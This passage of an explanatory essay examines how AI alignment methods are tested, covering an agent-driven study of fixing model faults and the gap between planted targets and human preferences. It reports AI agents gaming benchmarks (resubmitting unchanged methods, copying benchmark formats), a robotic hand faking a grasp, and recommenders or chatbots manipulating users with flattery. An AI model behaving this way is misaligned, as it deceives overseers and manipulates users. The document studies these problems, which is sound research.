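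The best methods closed from 26% (for sycophancy) to 96% (for reward hacking) of the headroom, with a median of about 59%. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the agents tried between 44 and 221 methods per fault and kept the best.

To check for this, Chen and colleagues hid one more benchmark per fault from the agents. The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults, so some of the gain carried over each time. The main results don't include the share that carried over, so the 26% to 96% range isn't a reliable estimate of the improvement on a new test.

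Two further checks were encouraging. For each hidden benchmark, the researchers took the leading method that did best and applied it to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, where the gain persisted. They also had Petri, the automated auditing agent, question the models in conversations of up to five turns. Models using the selected methods did better than the original models for almost every fault and conversation length.

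The number of benchmarks mattered, since the method that agents produced by optimizing only one did not generalize. Equal success on the benchmarks also didn't guarantee equal success elsewhere. In an extra experiment, agents had to submit only unusual methods. These scored at least as well as the ordinary ones on the benchmarks, but in Petri's conversations they did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

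Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On jailbreaks, the agents' method achieved 67% of the headroom and the best human idea achieved 10%. Chen and colleagues say that this isn't a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The result is better evidence for the value of many rounds of feedback than for who has better ideas.

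Monitoring flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts as cheating. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope that random variation would raise its score. In ten, an agent built training data that copied a benchmark's format. None of the flagged attempts became a winning method, although one lucky resubmission reached the top three.

In a final experiment, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. They closed 65% of the safety gap as measured by Petri, compared with 72% for the released model. The agents optimized Petri's score directly, so the score no longer served as an independent check.

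All the study's evaluations were automated. They show that gains on several benchmarks can carry over to other automated tests, but not that users would find the models more honest or less flattering. Chen and colleagues also caution that the results may not extend to faults that have no benchmark, and note that they didn't test whether the gains persist after extensive further training.

A hidden test offers little protection if it shares an accidental cue with the tests that researchers used to choose the method. This happened in causal discovery, where algorithms are meant to infer from data which variables cause which, and researchers often test them on simulated data. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, showed that in such data, variables further along the causal chain tend to vary more. If B is A plus random noise, and C is B plus more noise, then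 C varies most and A least, so sorting them by variation gives the causal order. A simple method based on this cue matched some leading algorithms. When the researchers rescaled all the variables to vary equally, those algorithms failed. In real data, the amount of variation can depend on arbitrary choices, such as whether a length is recorded in metres or centimetres. The traces that planting leaves in model organisms are a cue of the same kind.

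## The gap between an artificial target and human values

The case for relying on planted-target tests has two premises:

1. The method recovered a planted target.
2. Human values resemble that target in every respect that affects whether the method works.

If a method recovers a planted target, and human values resemble that target in the ways that affect how well the method works, the method should recover human values too. An experiment can establish only the first premise. Establishing the second would require comparing the planted target with human values, which nobody has written down.

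The gap between an artificial target and human values matters when a method relies on features that human values lack. A typical planted target stays fixed, ranks every pair of options, gives the same ranking however the question is asked, and belongs to one teacher, while human preferences can lack all four features. Other differences may not matter. A reward for delivering parcels has little in common with kindness, but this may make no difference to an algorithm that receives only someone's choices between two clips.

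### Answers that depend on the question

People can rank options differently when asked to price them than when asked to choose between them. A programmed teacher's ranking would stay the same because it scores each option and prefers the one with the higher score.

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked 173 students to choose between pairs of imaginary bets. In a typical pair, one bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The other had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The two bets have almost the same average value ($3.95 and $3.94). About an hour later, the students named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

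Of the 173 students, 127 put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safer bet. They reported equally strong preferences whether or not their prices later contradicted their choices, so they weren't simply indifferent between the bets. In a smaller experiment, 14 students played for real money and considered each decision three times. They still priced the long shot higher after 56% of their safe choices.

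Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, explains that people give more weight to whatever matches the form of the answer. A price is in dollars, so naming one draws attention to the size of the prize, while choosing between bets draws more attention to the odds. In one experiment he describes, preference reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were items such as cinema passes and dinners instead of money.

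A learner trained on these students' choices would conclude that they want the safer bets, while one trained on their prices would conclude that they want the riskier ones. Each could accurately predict the kind of data it was trained on. Slovic illustrates the problem with a joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as they look, the second calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." On the third view, people often construct a preference when asked for it, so there may be no earlier preference for a learner to recover.

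Economists tried hard to eliminate preference reversals, and two studies in the 1990s succeeded by using markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. The practice may have uncovered preferences that people already had or created new ones. Either way, people who rate chatbot replies rarely work under such conditions.

### Labels as survey data

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that researchers should treat preference labels as survey answers and check whether they measure a preference at all before combining them. A person with no opinion may answer only to be cooperative, or may form one on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

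In two public datasets, some people rated the same or equivalent conversations inconsistently. One person rated the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Another, rating how harmful it would be to ask for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems, gave 100 for one wording and 0 for another. These are extreme cases. In 281 comparisons of ratings for equivalent requests, the two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. The comparisons cover only three pairs of requests, so these percentages may not hold for other topics.

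The less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, so their inconsistency would not average out over many people as random inconsistency mostly would. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Part of the link between consistency and higher ratings may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing these raters would produce a better reward model.

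One objection is that a better noise model could handle all this, for example by giving each rater a separate level of reliability. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that someone who prefers reply A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth learning. But they argue that a noise model alone can't distinguish that person from someone who has no preference and is reacting to the wording or the order of the replies.

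Consistent answers can also be misleading. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another comforting, and a third practical. Each rater could repeat their own answers every time, so asking the questions again wouldn't reveal that they were judging different things.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also describe human feedback as survey measurement. They cite experiments in which people changed their answers when they believed they were training an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgment to teach it a norm. Such answers reflect what people want the system to learn, which may differ from what they would choose themselves.

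### Missing and conflicting preferences

A reward function gives every option a number, so it implies that any two options are either equally good or one is better. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people's preferences are incomplete. In their example, a person can stay in a democracy and risk severe poverty, or emigrate to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The person may think neither option is better without thinking they are equally good.

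A slightly higher salary abroad would break a tie between the options, but with a gap, the person may remain just as undecided. If a learner scores both options 5 and adds 0.1 for the higher salary, an assistant that maximizes this score will push the person to emigrate every time, even though the person has formed no preference for emigrating.

Some of the simulated teachers in B-Pref skip questions or call ties, but each has a complete reward function and does so only when the rewards are low or close together.

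Different people's preferences can also conflict. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a detailed answer that one user likes and another finds too long. A reward model trained on both users' labels gives the answer a single score, which hides their disagreement.

These problems are less serious in narrow tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single reward can work for buying groceries, planning a trip or solving maths homework, where people are usually willing to trade one value against another. The second premise is therefore more plausible for a shopping assistant than for one that advises people on where to live.

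### Preferences that the system changes

The hardest case for a planted-target test is a system that changes what its user wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, whose recommender system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them and rates the first one −100, but seeing it makes him a believer, and he rates each later one +100.

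Suppose the system shows Bob ten conspiracy theories, and showing him nothing would score 0. The total depends on which of his preferences count.

| Preferences used to judge all ten | Total score |
|---|---|
| Bob's original preferences | −1,000 |
| His preferences when he sees each one | +800 |
| His preferences at the end | +1,000 |

Even if an experimenter programmed both of Bob's reward functions and a learner recovered both exactly, the experimenter couldn't calculate the system's regret without first deciding which preferences count. An ordinary planted-target test has only one reward function, so the experimenter doesn't have to make that decision.

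Carroll and colleagues argue that existing training methods implicitly choose which of a person's changing preferences to count. A recommender trained to maximize clicks over time uses Bob's preferences at each moment, so converting him produces a net gain in clicks from the third recommendation onwards. They liken standard RLHF for chatbots to using a person's final preferences, because people judge a reply after reading it. This can reward a model for winning them over with flattery.

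Using only the original preferences can also go wrong. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that served only his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

Stopping the system from planning far ahead is also not enough. It removes the incentive to convert Bob, because the reward for that comes later, but a short-sighted system may still choose clickbait, which gets a click now and loses the user's trust later.

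Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of alignment for changing preferences. Each either allowed influence that seems objectionable or was too cautious to be practical. One of their own proposals allows a system to act only if every version of the person would think the result at least as good as having no system. In Bob's case, that rules out everything except doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of which of a person's preferences count when that person changes.

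### Whether preferences should be the target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant, even if a method could recover them perfectly.

Their argument starts from the fact that a preference only ranks options and doesn't include the reasons for the ranking. People form preferences from their values and reasons, such as wanting to be honest or to protect their health. When circumstances change, those reasons are a better guide to what a person would endorse than the old ranking is. Some preferences also shouldn't be satisfied, such as an angry person's wish to hurt someone.

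"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes aligning a system with the standards appropriate to its role. A good assistant, for example, would admit uncertainty about what the user wants, leave hard personal choices to the user, and refuse to harm others. Under this proposal, everyone affected would negotiate these standards.

In their view, RLHF already works partly like this. Labellers usually judge whether a reply is helpful, truthful or harmless rather than what they would like for themselves, so their choices are evidence about a standard.

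Much of the field still treats preferences as the target. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, which builds on Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' critique, reviews 94 papers and finds that most don't define values and rely heavily on preferences as a substitute. A 2026 research brief from the IEAI, an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, describes the same assumption in most widely used AI systems.

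If Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are right, the most relevant tests plant a standard, as *Inverse Constitutional AI* did with its written principles. The older results would still matter, because a system would have to learn the standard from human judgments, and it could overoptimize a learned score for "good assistance" like any other. But the standard itself would come from negotiation, and an experimenter can't plant the outcome before the negotiation has taken place.

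### From proxy to label and from label to intent

Gao and colleagues distinguish two gaps that can cause overoptimization. The first is between the proxy and the labels, and arises when the reward model fails to predict what labellers would choose. The second is between the labels and what people intend. As an example of the second, they cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball when it wasn't.

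Suppose the reward model gives the hand's trick 5 points, labellers would also give it 5, and it is worth 0 for the intended purpose. The first gap, between the reward model's score and the labellers', is 0. The second, between the labellers' score and the trick's worth for the intended purpose, is 5. A better reward model wouldn't help, because the existing one already predicts the labellers' score exactly.

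Gao and colleagues' experiments measure only the first gap, because their gold model's labels are the target. Other researchers' tests of remedies against gold models also measure only this gap. An ensemble that keeps the gold score from falling makes the policy follow the labels more closely, possibly including the labellers' mistakes.

Other designs measure the second gap, but only where the experimenter knows the intent. Wen, Zhong and colleagues could use hidden tests to find the wrong programs that people had accepted. In the delivery game, the experimenters had taught people dollar values and could check their choices against those values. Neither method works for a question such as how an assistant should comfort a grieving person, because there is no hidden test or list of values to check against.

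### Why failure can reveal more than success

One can accept all these differences and still defend planted-target tests. Simple targets leave out most of the difficulties of human values, so a method that can't recover a simple target is unlikely to recover a harder one.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in five proposed methods would work on human values, and that an easy planted-target test passes 95% of those methods but also 60% of the others.

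| Test | Chance that a method works, if it passes | Chance that it works, if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Easy test | 28% | 3% |
| Harder test that passes only 10% of bad methods | 70% | 1% |
| Easy test with a fault that fails half of the methods that should pass | 28% | 16% |

Before the test, each method has a 20% chance of working. Passing the easy test raises this only to 28%, because most bad methods pass too. Failing it lowers the chance to 3%. Passing the harder test is much stronger evidence that a method works. Many good methods fail the faulty test, so failing it is much weaker evidence that a method doesn't work.

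Nobody knows the real percentages. To estimate them, researchers would need a set of methods that they had already checked against human values.

A failure on a planted target is also easier to explain. When Tien and colleagues' robot spilled the food it was carrying, they could add the food to the reward model's inputs and see the problem disappear. If real users disliked a system's behaviour, the cause might be their labels, the reward model's inputs or the policy's training, and changing one of these at a time would be much harder.

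### When failure misleads

A method can fail a planted-target test for reasons that have little to do with whether it would work for people.

The experimenter may provide too little data. Gao and colleagues' reward models barely improved on chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, so a study that stopped at 1,000 might have concluded that reward models can't learn this target. Larger models needed about as many comparisons as smaller ones to do better than that, but Gao and colleagues note that some of their other internal results contradict this, so it may be a quirk of their setup.

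The settings may also be wrong for the method, as Gao and colleagues warned about their result on KL penalties. Or the test may lack something the method needs, as when the training code cut off the passages that Wen, Zhong and colleagues' model was supposed to read.

A learner may fail a test because the programmed teacher follows one rule and the learner assumes another. Such a failure may be better evidence of the mismatch than of how the learner would perform with people. A researcher can check for this by rerunning the test with a teacher that follows the rule the learner assumes.

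An artificial target can even be harder to recover than a real one. The method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* couldn't find a planted preference for poems that mention the sun, because it relies on concepts the model already has. Models learn from a lot of human writing about honesty and kindness, so the same method might do better with those values.

A model may match a familiar target, such as the conventional principles in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, without learning anything from the feedback, which can make a useless method look good. Arbitrary targets reduce this problem but can make a good method look bad. Testing both kinds helps to distinguish between what a method learns from feedback and what the model already knew.

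### Planting messier targets

Researchers can also make the planted target more like the real one. They have already done this for some of the differences.

| Complication | How researchers planted it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent answers | B-Pref's teachers made random mistakes | Two learning algorithms often did badly |
| Biased teachers | Shah and colleagues simulated short-sighted and overconfident demonstrators | Learning the biases from tasks with known rewards worked better than assuming the demonstrators were rational |
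| Missing comparisons | Knox and colleagues removed the pairs in which one clip ended early | One learner fell from near-optimal driving to far worse than random |
| Varied opinions of each reply | *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* planted an average and a spread for each reply | Extra questions about single replies made it possible to recover both |
| Changing preferences | Carroll and colleagues wrote out every reward function a person might come to have | All eight definitions of alignment had flaws |

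The first four rows have a clear standard of success because the experimenter can compare the learner's answer with one reward function, or with one average and spread per reply. The last row has no such standard. The reward functions in Carroll and colleagues' examples are already known, so no learner is needed, but it is difficult to decide what a system should do with them.

When an experimenter plants several teachers who want different things, whether a method passes the test can depend on how the experimenter scores replies. For example, a standard reward model can rank reply B above reply A even when 60% of the teachers prefer A. The model may then pass if the experimenter scores replies by how often they win across all the comparisons, but fail if the experimenter uses majority vote.

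The experimenter could avoid choosing between these rules by reporting the regret for each group separately. If the 60% lose 1 point when the system gives reply B and the 40% lose 3 points when it gives reply A, the average loss is 0.6 points with B and 1.2 with A, so averaging favours B even though the majority prefers A. Averaging also assumes that a point means the same to both groups, which the experimenter can guarantee for programmed teachers but not for people.
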